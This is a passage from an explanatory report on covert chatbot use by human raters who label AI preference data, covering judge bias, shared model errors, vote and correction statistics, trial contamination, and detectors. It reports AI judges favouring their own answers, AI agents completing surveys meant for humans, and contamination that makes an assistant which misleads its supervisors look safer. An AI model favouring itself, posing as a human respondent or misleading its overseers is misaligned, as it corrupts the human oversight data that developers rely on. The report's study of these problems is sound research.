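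In some of these cases, a developer might prefer the AI's verdict. In 37 comparisons, the AI judges agreed that one report had better charts and the other was more correct. Users chose the more correct report 40.5% of the time, while the judges chose it 68% to 78% of the time. Chatbot labels could therefore encourage sounder analysis while misrepresenting what users like. But this evidence is partly circular because the AI judges also decided which report was more correct.

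The direction of the bias also varies with the material. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) finds that AI judges and people have substantially different preferences among long answers with citations, but that the differences vary by dataset. A developer therefore can't correct for covert use by subtracting one standard chatbot bias.

### When a chatbot judges its relatives

Carla may use the same chatbot that wrote one of the answers she is comparing. To test whether a chatbot favours its own answers, researchers have to separate favouritism from quality, because a strong model may rank its own answers highly when they are in fact better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) does this by comparing how different judges ranked the same answer. Eight models from four developers answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each model then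 ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model had written them.

On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models did. All eight models showed this bias, including those whose answers ranked among the weakest. Telling the judges which model wrote each answer slightly reduced the bias, so it does not depend on their having that information.

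Model judges can also favor answers from related models. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested four families of older open-weight models, and no model judged its own answers. Judges supported answers from their own family 6.7 percentage points more than judges from other families supported the same answers. Familiar wording may partly explain this. Text from the same family was more predictable to the judge, and adjusting for predictability reduced the estimated effect by 61%, although this does not prove that predictability caused the effect. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) had already linked judges' scores to similarity between models more generally.

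*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no sign of family bias among the three models whose answers it examined. Where the bias does exist, it may have only a modest effect on a partly contaminated dataset. If 30% of labels come from a chatbot that gives its own family an extra 6.7 points, the dataset shifts by about two points. That could change which of two nearly equal models wins, but it would not overturn a 60% majority by itself.

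The order of the answers affected these older judges far more. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the two answers, the judges named a different winner in 55% of cases, and they chose the first answer 78% of the time. A rater who pastes each pair into such a chatbot once would mostly record which answer came first. If the developer randomises the order, the resulting labels would look more like random clicking than a consistent preference.

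### Mistakes that models share

Covert users' labels can contain the same errors even if they choose different chatbots. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to 15 models. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer of all 15 was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one model gave the right answer.

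More accurate models may not remove this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they tend to share more of their mistakes, including some models with no publicly known connection. Confident agreement between two companies' models also doesn't prove that an answer is right. In a small exploratory sample of 46 hard science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found six that all four models answered wrongly, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were confident in most of the mistakes they shared.

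If ten raters use chatbots that all accept the same false claim in a legal memo, a reward model trained on their labels may learn to reward that claim, and another AI model used to check the labels could miss the error too.

### More uniform writing and opinions

Chatbot-written labels can be better individually but make a worse collection because they are too similar. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), the EPFL team repeated its task of summarising medical abstracts with workers on Prolific, a month after its first survey of crowdworkers. Summaries that the team's classifier attributed to AI kept 40% of the abstracts' key terms, compared with 31% for the others, but they were also much more alike, scoring 45.6% on a measure of uniformity against 27.1%. The classifier may have exaggerated the difference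 in uniformity by missing AI summaries that were less typical.

The original 2019 task was meant to show how information gets lost when people retell it. A chatbot summary that keeps more key terms is useless for that purpose, even if it is a good summary. Similarly, a developer who pays a hundred reviewers to write critiques for training wants their different ways of finding fault, but may receive variations on one chatbot's list.

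Covert chatbot use can also make annotators' choices more uniform. The seven students in the story experiment differed widely. One preferred the reasoning model's story in 37% of all pairs and another in 80%, including pairs from a similar comparison between two OpenAI models. The AI judge favoured the reasoning model in 98.3%. A reward model trained on the students' votes would score the two models' stories nearly equally, while one trained on the judge's verdicts would strongly favour the reasoning model's.

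### Why this is not quite model collapse

*Model collapse* is the progressive loss of variety and accuracy in models that learn from the output of earlier models. Suppose 1% of human texts use an unusual expression, and a developer trains a model on 100 of them. The chance that none of the 100 contains the expression is 37% ($0.99^{100}$), and in that case the model never learns it. A second model trained only on the first model's output can't learn it either. Other rare features disappear in later rounds, and the output becomes less varied. Veselovsky and colleagues cite a 2023 paper on this effect by Shumailov and others as a reason to worry about AI-written crowdsourced data.

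The experiments that established model collapse trained each generation mainly on text from the one before. Partly contaminated ratings are different because honest raters supply new information in every round, even if the raters' chatbot learns from contaminated data. In the earlier example, 60% of people prefer A, 30% of labels come from a chatbot, and 48% of labels favour A after the first round. If each later chatbot picks A as often as the previous round's labels did, the honest raters gradually correct the error, raising the share to 56.4% in the second round and 58.9% in the third.

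Training can prevent this recovery if it makes the chatbot pick the higher-scoring answer every time. After the first round, B leads slightly, so the new chatbot always picks B. Support for A then comes only from honest raters and stays at 42% in every later round. The ranking remains wrong for as long as the contamination continues, but the data do not get steadily worse as they do in model collapse.

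These calculations are simplified illustrations, not observations of real chatbots. The risk is closer to that in the original experiments when annotators write example answers or critiques, because a model trained to imitate this text learns directly from its wording. Training on rankings only makes a model produce an existing kind of answer more often, though it can still reduce variety by rewarding one kind too much.

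### What training experiments have tested

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how wrong labels affect reward models by randomly swapping between 0% and 50% of the labels in a public set of human preferences and training models of two sizes on the results. The average difference in score between preferred and rejected answers fell by half when 16% of labels were swapped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point when 10% were swapped, so a developer who checked only accuracy could miss the damage.

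Wu then used the smaller differences in score to explain why the damaged reward models were worse at selecting answers. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and the reward models selected the best ones. The more labels Wu had swapped, the less the selection improved the answers. With half the labels swapped, the selected answers were no better than random picks, although the reward model's own scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from. A reward model trained on the unswapped labels judged the selected answers, so the experiment did not directly measure what people would think of them.

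If 30% of labels come from a chatbot that disagrees with people a third of the time, covert use changes roughly 10% of labels. At that level the random swaps did limited damage. But a chatbot's disagreements aren't random. Nakamura and colleagues found that models and people disagree most on close calls, the texts that also divide people. In Wu's data, swapping the closest 30% of comparisons nearly destroyed the reward model's signal, while swapping the clearest 30% left it largely intact. The damage from covert use would probably fall between that of the random swaps and this extreme case, because a chatbot would not reverse every close call.

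Human preference data can contain labels that harm training even when no annotator uses a chatbot. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), training on the 20% of comparisons with the weakest estimated preferences made a reward model worse, and reversing their labels helped. Labels produced with covert chatbot use should therefore be compared with the flawed labels that people produce on their own.

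Neither experiment used labels that raters had copied from a chatbot. Experiments have tested whether wrong labels weaken a reward model, and Wu's also tested whether this leads to worse answers being selected. Separate studies have measured disagreement between people and AI judges. The claim that covert labels can reverse a real reward model is still an inference from the mixture formula, as is the effect on a chatbot trained with that model.

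The closest evidence on the effects of covert use comes from experiments with openly AI-made labels, and their results differ. AI labels matched human ones in the academic work that Lambert describes, while the Skywork team gained far more from people with tools than from language models alone. Both comparisons rely largely on benchmark scores, which can stay the same or rise while a model moves away from the preferences of the people who were supposed to rate it.

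## Why does it matter whether those who run the pipeline know?

A developer needs to know whether raters used AI because every way of combining labels relies on an assumption about where they came from. Covert use can make that assumption false without the developer noticing. The developer's knowledge doesn't affect the quality of a single label. If Carla had secretly used Ben's critic and tested its warning as he did, her label would be as good as his.

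The three calculations below estimate the errors that covert chatbot use causes in common uses of human labels: taking a majority vote, correcting an AI's labels, and testing whether an assistant helps. The inputs are invented for illustration, so how each error arises matters more than its size.

### Counting votes

Developers often ask several people to judge the same item and accept the majority verdict. The justification is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. If voters are right more often than wrong and make their mistakes independently, a larger group is more likely to reach the right verdict, and the probability approaches certainty as the group grows. For three voters who are each right with probability $p$, the majority is right with probability

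$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

The first term covers the cases where all three raters are right, and the second covers those where exactly two are. If each rater is 80% accurate, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. This assumes that the items are yes-or-no questions of equal difficulty and that the raters make mistakes independently.

Now suppose that two of the three raters secretly copy the same chatbot, which is 85% accurate. Their votes always match, so they form the majority and the honest rater's vote never changes the result. The panel is therefore right 85% of the time, even though each copied vote is more likely to be right than the one it replaced. The table compares this panel with the honest one and with a panel in which the developer openly counts the chatbot as one vote alongside two independent people.

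| | Three independent people | Two secretly copy one chatbot | Two people and the chatbot, openly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority verdicts that are right | 89.6% | 85.0% | 91.2% |
| Average agreement between two votes | 68% | 81% | 70% |
| Items with a unanimous verdict | 52% | 71% | 55% |
| Unanimous verdicts that are right | 98.5% | 95.8% | 98.9% |
| Split verdicts where the majority is right | 80.0% | 58.6% | 81.8% |

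Without gold labels, developers often treat agreement as a sign of quality, but here agreement rises as accuracy falls. Two independent raters who are each right with probability $a$ agree with probability $a^2 + (1-a)^2$. A developer who sees 81% agreement and believes the raters are independent would conclude that each is about 89% accurate and that their majority is right about 97% of the time, when it is actually right 85% of the time.

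The open panel's 91.2% is partly due to its including two people's judgement, while the contaminated panel includes only one's. If the developer learned which two votes were copies but collected nothing more, it would have one chatbot vote and one human vote. Its best policy would be to follow the chatbot whenever they disagreed, which still gives 85%. But it would now know that a vote was missing and that a new one would help on the 29% of items where the chatbot and the honest rater disagree. Having another person decide only those items raises accuracy to 91.2%, the same as having that person rate everything.

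Covert chatbot use can also make a panel more accurate. If honest raters are only 70% accurate, the majority vote of three is right 78.4% of the time. If two of the three secretly copy a chatbot that is 85% accurate, the majority is right 85% of the time. Openly combining the chatbot's vote with those of two honest raters gives 84.7%, slightly worse than the chatbot alone. A developer who didn't know about the copying would keep paying for human votes and credit the accuracy to people, whereas one who knew would stop paying for those votes or find better raters.

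Hiring more raters does not necessarily help. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) analyses a standard model in which each voter follows an outside "opinion leader" with some probability and otherwise decides alone. A popular chatbot fits this role well. For raters who are 80% accurate on yes-or-no questions, Karge's theorem guarantees that a large enough panel will be right as long as each rater copies the chatbot less than 37.5% of the time. If they copy it 40% of the time, only 48% of votes are right on the items the chatbot gets wrong, so a very large panel would almost always repeat its mistakes.

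This may be hard to detect from correlations between votes. Karge shows that when the leader is as accurate as the voters, the correlation between two votes is the square of the probability of copying. If raters copy 30% of the time, their votes would have a correlation of just 0.09, which a developer could easily dismiss.

### When raters use different chatbots

Different models often make the same mistakes, so it helps less if two covert raters consult different ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that on one large set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. They would have agreed 33% of the time if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers.

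Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what such overlap does to a panel. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. Kohli converted the average correlation between the models' errors, $\bar\phi$, into an effective number of independent votes:

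$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. It was right on 72.0% of items, while the best single model scored 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

Some of these "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, since the correct answer was only the majority view. But a second task, choosing the better of two answers where the correct choice was fixed in advance, gave a similar result of 2.0 effective votes. Human panels did better on the sentence tasks, where they were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes by a rough estimate.

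Kohli's figures suggest that, in the three-person panel, it is a much smaller problem if the two covert raters copy different chatbots than if they copy the same one. Suppose the two chatbots are each 85% accurate and their errors have the 0.44 correlation that Kohli found on the preference task. The majority is then right 89.3% of the time, almost the same as with three honest people. The developer still loses some accuracy, because independent errors would have given 92.7%, and it can't tell which situation it is in.

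Correlations can be far higher on other tasks. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), three models from different companies made trading calls on shares, and their errors had a correlation of 0.96, so three votes gave little more information than one. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with the 64.9% predicted for independent voters.

Kohli's study also shows the limits of knowing where votes came from. Kohli knew which model had cast each vote and tried several ways of weighting the votes, some of which used the correct answers. Of the methods that worked consistently, none closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. A developer can use a record of where votes came from to see that it lacks independent evidence, but the record cannot supply that evidence.

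### Correcting an AI's labels

A developer that wants to know how often people approve of its chatbot's answers can't afford to ask people about millions of them. An AI can label them all cheaply, but its standards may differ from people's. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues proposed a way to combine the two, which they called *prediction-powered inference*. It takes the average of the AI's labels over the large set, then adds the average difference between human and AI labels on a small set that people have also checked:

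$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(Y_j - f(X_j)\big)$$

Here $f$ is the AI's label, $Y$ is the human label, $N$ is the number of items in the large set, and $n$ is the number in the checked set. Suppose people approve of 60% of answers and the AI approves of 75%. On the checked items, human approval is on average 15 points lower than the AI's, so the method subtracts 15 from 75 and recovers 60%.

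Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) stress in *Prediction-Powered Inference* that the method assumes nothing about the AI. Its labels can be biased in any direction, and the correction will remove the bias. The assumptions all concern the rest of the data. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) lists two of them: the checked items must be a random sample from the same population as the others, and the AI must not have been trained on the data it helps to analyse. The method also assumes that the human labels come from people, which is so basic that it is easy to overlook.

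If 30% of the "human" labels are copies of the AI's, approval in the checked set rises to 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 75% = 64.5%. The measured difference shrinks from 15 points to 10.5, so the method returns 64.5% instead of 60%. This assumes that raters copy at random and use the same AI that the developer is correcting. If they used another chatbot, the estimate would move towards that chatbot's approval rate instead.

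The error range usually gets narrower as well. A formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows why. In simpler notation, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N} + \frac{d - b^2}{n}$$

where $p$ is the AI's approval rate, $d$ is the share of checked items on which the human and AI labels differ, and $b$ is the average difference. Copying creates items on which the two labels can't differ, so $d$ falls.

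Suppose there are 10,000 AI labels and 500 items checked by people, whose own judgments differ from the AI's on a quarter of items. If people label honestly, the estimate is 60%, with a 95% range of about 56% to 64%. If they copy 30% of their labels from the AI, the estimate rises to 64.5% and the range narrows to about 61% to 68%, which excludes the true value of 60%. If they copy every label, the correction is zero and the estimate is 75%, give or take less than one point.

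Collecting more checked labels would only narrow the range around the wrong number. Discarding the AI's labels wouldn't help either, because the checked labels themselves average 64.5%.

Several refinements share this weakness. *PPI++* (2023) adjusts the weight of the AI's labels according to how good they appear, so that a poor AI doesn't make the estimate less precise than one based on human labels alone. Copied labels make the AI look better than it is, which would increase its weight. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) uses the AI's judgements to guide which items people check. This makes better use of a limited budget, but if it sends people the difficult items, those may be the ones they are most tempted to hand to a chatbot. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) describes this family of methods as reliable when "anchored by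 human labels".

### What happens without a correction

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested how often AI labels lead researchers to wrong conclusions. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science and had 18 language models produce 13 million labels. They tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For each one, they compared the conclusion from AI labels with that from human labels.

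The best models led to a wrong conclusion in about 31% of cases and the smallest in about half. These figures give equal weight to false positives (finding an effect that the human labels did not show) and to missing or reversing an effect that they did show. GPT-4o, one of the best models tested, had a false-positive rate of 26%, missed 32% of real effects and reversed 4%.

Even accurate labels could lead to wrong conclusions. One model scored 96% on a task and still had a 16% risk of producing one. Mistakes spread evenly across two groups tend to blur the difference between them, but mistakes concentrated in one group can create a false difference or reverse a real one. For several models and tasks, the AI's errors distorted conclusions more than the same number of random errors would have.

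These percentages probably overstate the risk with current models, since the newest ones in the study date from 2025. They also depend on the hypotheses tested. Many results were close to the conventional threshold for statistical significance, where a few changed labels can determine whether a result is significant, and the human-labelled results were also estimates from a sample.

Baumann and colleagues tested 21 ways of using a small number of human labels to reduce the errors. Using 100 human labels alone gave a false-positive rate of about 10%, while mixing human and AI labels without correction gave 30% to 38%. Statistical corrections similar to prediction-powered inference brought false positives down to about the level of the human labels, and one reached the intended 5%. But the corrections missed real effects much more often than the uncorrected mixture did, by up to 60 percentage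 points. They remove bias partly by widening the error range, which can hide small effects. On average, 1,000 human labels alone worked better than any method involving AI labels, though they still left about a 20% risk of error.

A dataset with covert chatbot use is also an uncorrected mixture of human and AI labels, but the researcher believes it is purely human. The rate of 30% to 38% is probably too high for a dataset in which a third of the labels covertly come from a chatbot, because AI labels usually made up most of the mixtures that Baumann and colleagues tested. More importantly, every remedy they recommend depends on reliable human labels. They removed items on which annotators disagreed and treated the remaining human labels as free of error. If a researcher follows their advice and buys 100 labels from human annotators, but 30 come from a chatbot, the researcher has less protection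 than the study suggests.

### Testing whether an assistant helps

Developers testing an assistant also need to know which raters had help. Suppose the assistant raises raters' accuracy from 75% to 83%, a gain of 8 points. If everyone in the assisted group uses it, but 30% of the unassisted control group secretly gets equally good help, the control group's accuracy rises to 77.4% and the measured gain falls to 5.6 points. The developer would then need about twice as many raters to detect the gain with the same reliability.

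If the covert users have a better chatbot that raises them to 90%, the control group scores 79.5% and the measured gain falls to 3.5 points, which may make a good assistant seem not worth its cost.

Covert chatbot use also makes the harm from AI assistance look smaller than it is. If 30% of the unassisted raters in the fact-checking trial by Jain and colleagues had secretly relied on the AI's verdicts, the measured drop in accuracy on sentences the AI got wrong would have been about 11 points instead of 16. This may be the more dangerous mistake for an AI developer, because it makes an assistant that misleads its human supervisors look safer.

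Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, describe an experiment with a contaminated control group. In late 2025, 1,174 adults in Argentina answered an email from an imaginary boss about a business problem. A random half had a built-in assistant based on GPT-4.1. Everyone was told not to consult outside sources, and a warning appeared if they left the page.

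During the task, 31% of the control group left the page anyway. The researchers had saved each person's answer every minute, so they could look for signs of AI text that the participant later edited out. They found direct evidence of AI use, such as fragments of a chatbot conversation, for 6% of the control group. Another 7% had a sudden jump in word count similar to those of participants who used the assistant. The researchers therefore estimated that 13% of the control group had used AI. Because they only examined people who left the page, they could have missed those who consulted a chatbot on their phones.

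Overall, 84% of the assisted group used the assistant, and some of the control group used AI covertly, so the two groups differed in AI use by about 71 percentage points instead of 100. Cruces and colleagues report the effect of having access to the assistant, which was 1.24 standard deviations for less educated participants and 0.83 for the others. They describe these estimates as conservative because of the control group's AI use. Dividing each effect by the difference in use gives a rough estimate of the effect of using AI, about 1.8 and 1.2 standard deviations. This is valid only if the covert help was about as good as the official help and if being assigned to a group affected performance only through AI use.

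The second condition can fail. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists contamination as one of several threats to such trials. People who know they have been denied AI may lose motivation, which makes the AI look more helpful, or work harder to prove themselves, which makes it look less helpful. Even a complete record of AI use would not show these reactions.

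A control group without AI is also becoming harder to maintain. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, compared software developers' work on tasks where they could use AI and tasks where they could not. It is now redesigning the study because of severe selection effects, meaning that the people or tasks in a trial differ systematically from those it should represent. METR says wider adoption of AI has made AI's effect on individual tasks harder to measure.

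Contamination could make a model seem less dangerous in trials that test whether AI helps people do dangerous work in chemistry or biology. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for such tests, accepts that evaluators usually can't prevent every form of contamination and asks them to report what they did about it.

### Is it knowledge, or everything that comes with it?

Ben's and Carla's cases differ in the model, the design and the incentives, as well as in whether the developer knows. Any of these differences could explain why Ben's help is more useful, so we need cases in which they vary separately.

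AI help can be badly designed even when those who run the pipeline know about it. Schroeder and colleagues knew which annotators had seen GPT-4's suggested themes, but those annotators' labels still moved sharply towards the suggestions. For one theme, trust in community organisations, GPT-4 scored 0.28 when compared with unassisted annotators and 0.82 when compared with those who had seen its suggestions. The researchers could discover this because they also had an unassisted group. A company that gave everybody the same suggestions would know who had been helped, but could not tell how much the help had changed the labels.

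Disclosing that the suggestions came from an AI hardly reduced their influence, so informing raters is no substitute for a comparison group. Annotators also did not object to the help. Schroeder and colleagues found that annotators, on average, rated the suggestions between "somewhat" and fully helpful and accurate.

The design of AI assistance affects ratings even when the developer's knowledge of it stays the same. In the fact-checking trial, the researchers knew equally well what each group had seen, but only one form of help improved overall accuracy. Because they knew which help each group had received, they could tell which design was better.

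Sanctioned help can also create the correlated votes that make covert use harmful. If three raters all see the same verdict from an 85% accurate assistant and always accept it, their majority is 85% accurate, even if the developer has carefully recorded the help. The developer benefits from knowing about the help only by acting on it, for example by showing the verdict to only one of the three raters or by counting their agreement as a single vote. Jain and colleagues attribute the success of their hybridisation partly to the fact that human and AI errors did not rise together. If the people who received the uncertain sentences had copied the AI, the developer would have paid for ratings that added nothing.

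### When the developer knows only the average

In the opposite case, individual use is hidden but the average rate is known. A developer may learn from an anonymous survey that about 30% of labels come from a chatbot without learning which ones, and for some purposes knowing the rate is enough.

In the trial, dividing the measured gain of 5.6 points by 0.7 gives the true gain of 8. In the approval example, the developer can reverse the mixture. If $y$ is the contaminated average, $c$ the contamination rate and $m$ the chatbot's approval rate, the human average is

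$$\theta = \frac{y - cm}{1 - c} = \frac{0.645 - 0.3 \times 0.75}{0.7} = 0.60$$

The same formula corrects the reversed ranking in the earlier example, where contamination reduced support for the short reply from 60% to 48%. The developer would have to run the chatbot on the same pairs to find out how often it picks each reply, so it would need to know which chatbot the raters use. It would not have to identify the individual raters who use it.

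The correction makes the estimate less precise. With 500 checked items, the error range in the approval example becomes about 5 points either way, compared with 4 points for 500 honest labels. The corrected estimate is also sensitive to the assumed rate of chatbot use. Correcting the 64.5% average with the 33% and 46% rates from Veselovsky and colleagues' first study would give 59.3% and 55.6%, respectively.

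A more serious problem is that copying may be concentrated on certain items. Suppose that a third of the answers are long, and that raters use a chatbot for 90% of these and none of the others. The average rate of chatbot use is still 30%. If people approve of 50% of the long answers and 65% of the others, their true average approval is 60%. If the chatbot approves of 80% of the long answers and 72.5% of the others, its average is 75%, as before. The contaminated average is now 69%, and correcting it with the 30% rate of chatbot use gives 66.4%. To recover 60%, the developer needs a separate rate of chatbot use for each type of item.

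Knowing the average rate of chatbot use also doesn't show which labels came from a chatbot. If three raters split two to one, the developer can't tell whether the two in the majority reached the same judgment themselves or copied it from the same chatbot. If it knows only that 30% of labels are suspect, it may trust all of them less, including those from honest raters. The method that Zhang and colleagues propose can reveal somewhat more about individual raters, but only if the developer samples a model whose answers resemble those of the chatbot the raters use.

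### What knowledge adds and what it cannot repair

A developer can draw better conclusions from the labels it already has if it knows which ones involved AI help. With a record for each label, it can count copied votes once, leave them out of the human sample used to correct an AI, and compare people who had help with people who did not. If it later discovers that an AI critic misread a coding rule for a month, it can find the affected labels and pay people to redo them. If it knew only the average rate of AI help, it would have to redo everything or keep the mistakes.

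The labels themselves change because of other features of the arrangement, namely the model, the interface and the raters' incentives. A better model makes fewer mistakes, and a better interface makes raters less likely to accept them. A rater with permission to use an assistant can report that it keeps getting something wrong, while a rater who might be dismissed for using a chatbot has a reason to stay silent. Knowing about the assistance makes improvements easier, since a developer can't test or replace a model it doesn't know about, but it doesn't guarantee them, because a company could log every use of a poor assistant and never read the logs.

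If an annotator submits a chatbot's preference without forming her own, a developer who finds out can remove the label, but no record will show what she prefers. The developer would have to ask her again, and her new answer may be influenced by the chatbot's verdict if she has already seen it.

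## Can covert use be detected or prevented?

Developers can reduce covert chatbot use and catch some of it, but they can rarely prove that a particular label came from a chatbot. They have more evidence when a rater writes a critique, which leaves text and keystrokes to examine, than when a rater picks one of two answers, which may leave only a click.

### The EPFL prevention experiment

In July 2023, about three weeks after measuring chatbot use on Prolific, Veselovsky and colleagues tested ways to prevent it. They randomly assigned 720 workers to nine versions of their task, which was to summarise a medical abstract. Each version paired one of three kinds of request with one of three kinds of obstacle.

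The team told some workers nothing about chatbots. It discouraged others indirectly, by asking them to summarise the abstract in their own words, and told a third group not to use ChatGPT or other AI, warning that the researchers would be monitoring this. A third of the workers faced no obstacle to copying the abstract into a chatbot. For the others, the team either showed the abstract as an image, so that they couldn't copy its text, or disabled copying and pasting.

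The team estimated chatbot use in three ways. A classifier gave the probability that a chatbot had written each summary, and the team averaged these probabilities. The team also asked workers afterwards whether they had used AI, and promised that the answer would not affect their pay. Finally, it counted workers who left strong signs, such as formatting from ChatGPT's web page or a finishing time too short for a person to have read the abstract and typed the summary. The classifier gave these estimates:

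| | No obstacle | Abstract as an image | No copying or pasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect request | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

A direct request with either obstacle cut chatbot use from nearly 30% to about 16%. Each version had only about 80 workers, so the individual figures are imprecise. The 95% range for the unrestricted version was 21% to 35%. When the team analysed all nine versions together, the direct request and both obstacles clearly reduced use. The indirect request lowered it by only two percentage points, which could be chance. The direct request included a warning about monitoring, so it is unclear whether workers complied out of goodwill or fear of being caught.

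The three measures gave different estimates of how common chatbot use was. In the unrestricted version, 15.8% of workers admitted it and 10.9% left strong signs. Only 11 of the 31 workers who left such signs in the whole experiment admitted using AI. Among workers who received a direct request and couldn't paste, none left strong signs, but the classifier still estimated chatbot use at 16%. Blocking pasting prevents some covert use, but it also hides some of the use that remains, because workers who can't paste can't leave a chatbot's formatting behind.

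Prevention did not clearly improve the summaries. Chatbot-written summaries kept more key terms than human-written ones but were more alike. In the journal version (2025), Veselovsky and colleagues report that the restrictions had no significant effect on how alike the summaries were, while asking workers directly not to use AI reduced the key terms they kept by 5.8%. A similar drop appeared among the summaries that the classifier attributed to people, so the loss of chatbot summaries doesn't fully explain it. The team suspects that the request made even workers who wrote their own summaries reluctant to reuse phrases from the abstract.

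Some of these obstacles have become less effective. Chatbots can now read images, as the journal version acknowledges. Xu and Malkin tried blocking copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk in 2025 and estimated that at least 27.5% of participants still used a chatbot. Without the block they flagged 84%, though they had to use different evidence for the two figures. The block did not necessarily get chatbot users to do the work themselves, since 29% of participants gave worthless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy.

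On Prolific, Xu and Malkin asked 50 people to promise not to use AI and flagged none of them for using it, compared with four of another 50 who received no request. The groups were too small to rule out chance. A request may also work on AI agents, which can fill in web pages for a user. In February 2026, they gave three commercial agents a survey that asked for human answers. Gemini's and Claude's agents each refused all 30 times, while Perplexity's completed 7 of 30 attempts. Without the request, Claude's agent had completed 17 of 30 and Perplexity's 21.

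### What text detectors can show

A text detector estimates whether a chatbot wrote a passage. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of detector error. The false-positive rate is the share of human passages the detector attributes to AI, and the false-negative rate is the share of AI passages it misses.

Detectors have improved greatly since the EPFL team found GPTZero unreliable in 2023. The research group Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three detectors on 495 human passages, nearly all published before ChatGPT existed, and on passages by three recent language models. The models wrote some of their passages from a simple prompt and others by imitating an author's style from five writing samples.

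| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages wrongly flagged | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| AI passages missed, simple prompt | 0% | 1% | Under 1% |
| AI passages missed, imitated style | 10% | 11% | 18% |

In scientific writing, each detector missed about a quarter of the imitations. Detectors are therefore likely to catch a rater who pastes in an unedited critique that is long enough, but less likely to catch one who puts some effort into style.

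Raters' comments are harder to classify than the passages in Epoch AI's test. Those passages were about 500 words long, and their human authors were established writers, whereas a rater may write three sentences in a second language. The test also included no passages that a person drafted and a chatbot then polished. Velutharambath and colleagues describe detecting such mixed text as far from solved. Even a detector that always identified who wrote a comment could not show whether the rater or a chatbot chose the better answer.

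People can also spot chatbot writing, though imperfectly. Two researchers on Xu and Malkin's team read the survey answers and judged which participants had used AI. Of the participants they suspected, 80% had also been flagged for copying, pasting or admitting to AI use, while the other six had not. The researchers did not suspect 11 other participants who had been flagged. The study had no confirmed cases, so no one knows which of these judgements were right.

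### Keystrokes and screens

A web page can record how an answer was entered as well as what it contains. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports on a tool that does this, which the researchers used with 928 Prolific participants between May and July 2025. The two warning signs were pasted text and far fewer keystrokes than the answer would need. The researchers then compared each flagged answer with the recorded keystrokes to see whether the participant could have typed it. About 9% of participants had submitted text that they apparently did not type on the page, despite measures to deter this.

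These participants did up to 1.5 standard deviations better than the others, but their questionnaire answers were less consistent. This fits the possibility raised earlier that some people use a chatbot for the hard parts of a study and click carelessly through the rest. In simulations, cheating at this level shrank measured effects by 10% and meant a study could need up to 30% more participants.

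Keystroke records are better evidence than an impression of someone's style, but they show only that text came from outside the page, and a rater may have written it in a word processor. A single copy or paste is very weak evidence of chatbot use, since 31% of Xu and Malkin's participants copied or pasted.

Leaving the page is an even weaker sign of covert use. A rule based on frequent switching between browser tabs classified about 80% of Xu and Malkin's participants correctly. But they suspected only 46 of the 199 people in that analysis, so a rule that flagged nobody would have been right 77% of the time.

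Prolific sells an automated check that examines more than 15 kinds of behaviour, including pasting and tab switching. Prolific reports a false-positive rate of 0.6% and a precision of 98.7%, so 98.7% of the answers the check flagged in testing were not authentic. On a page for participants, the company calls the same figure "accuracy", which normally means the share of all verdicts that are right.

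Prolific also has a newer check for AI agents. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), it flagged all 125 surveys completed by agents and none of the 124 completed by people. With only 124 human surveys, the true false-alarm rate could still be above 2%. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had shown that AI can complete surveys undetected, objected that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and that outsiders couldn't test the tool. The test also gives little evidence about whether the check would catch Carla, who does the clicking herself.

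Recording the rater's screen would show a chatbot open in another window. Xu and Malkin suggest it only as a last resort, because it invades privacy and people can still get around it. All these methods monitor one computer, so they may miss help from a second device. Supervising raters in an office would mostly solve this problem, but would exclude many of the people who do this work from home.

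### False accusations and privacy

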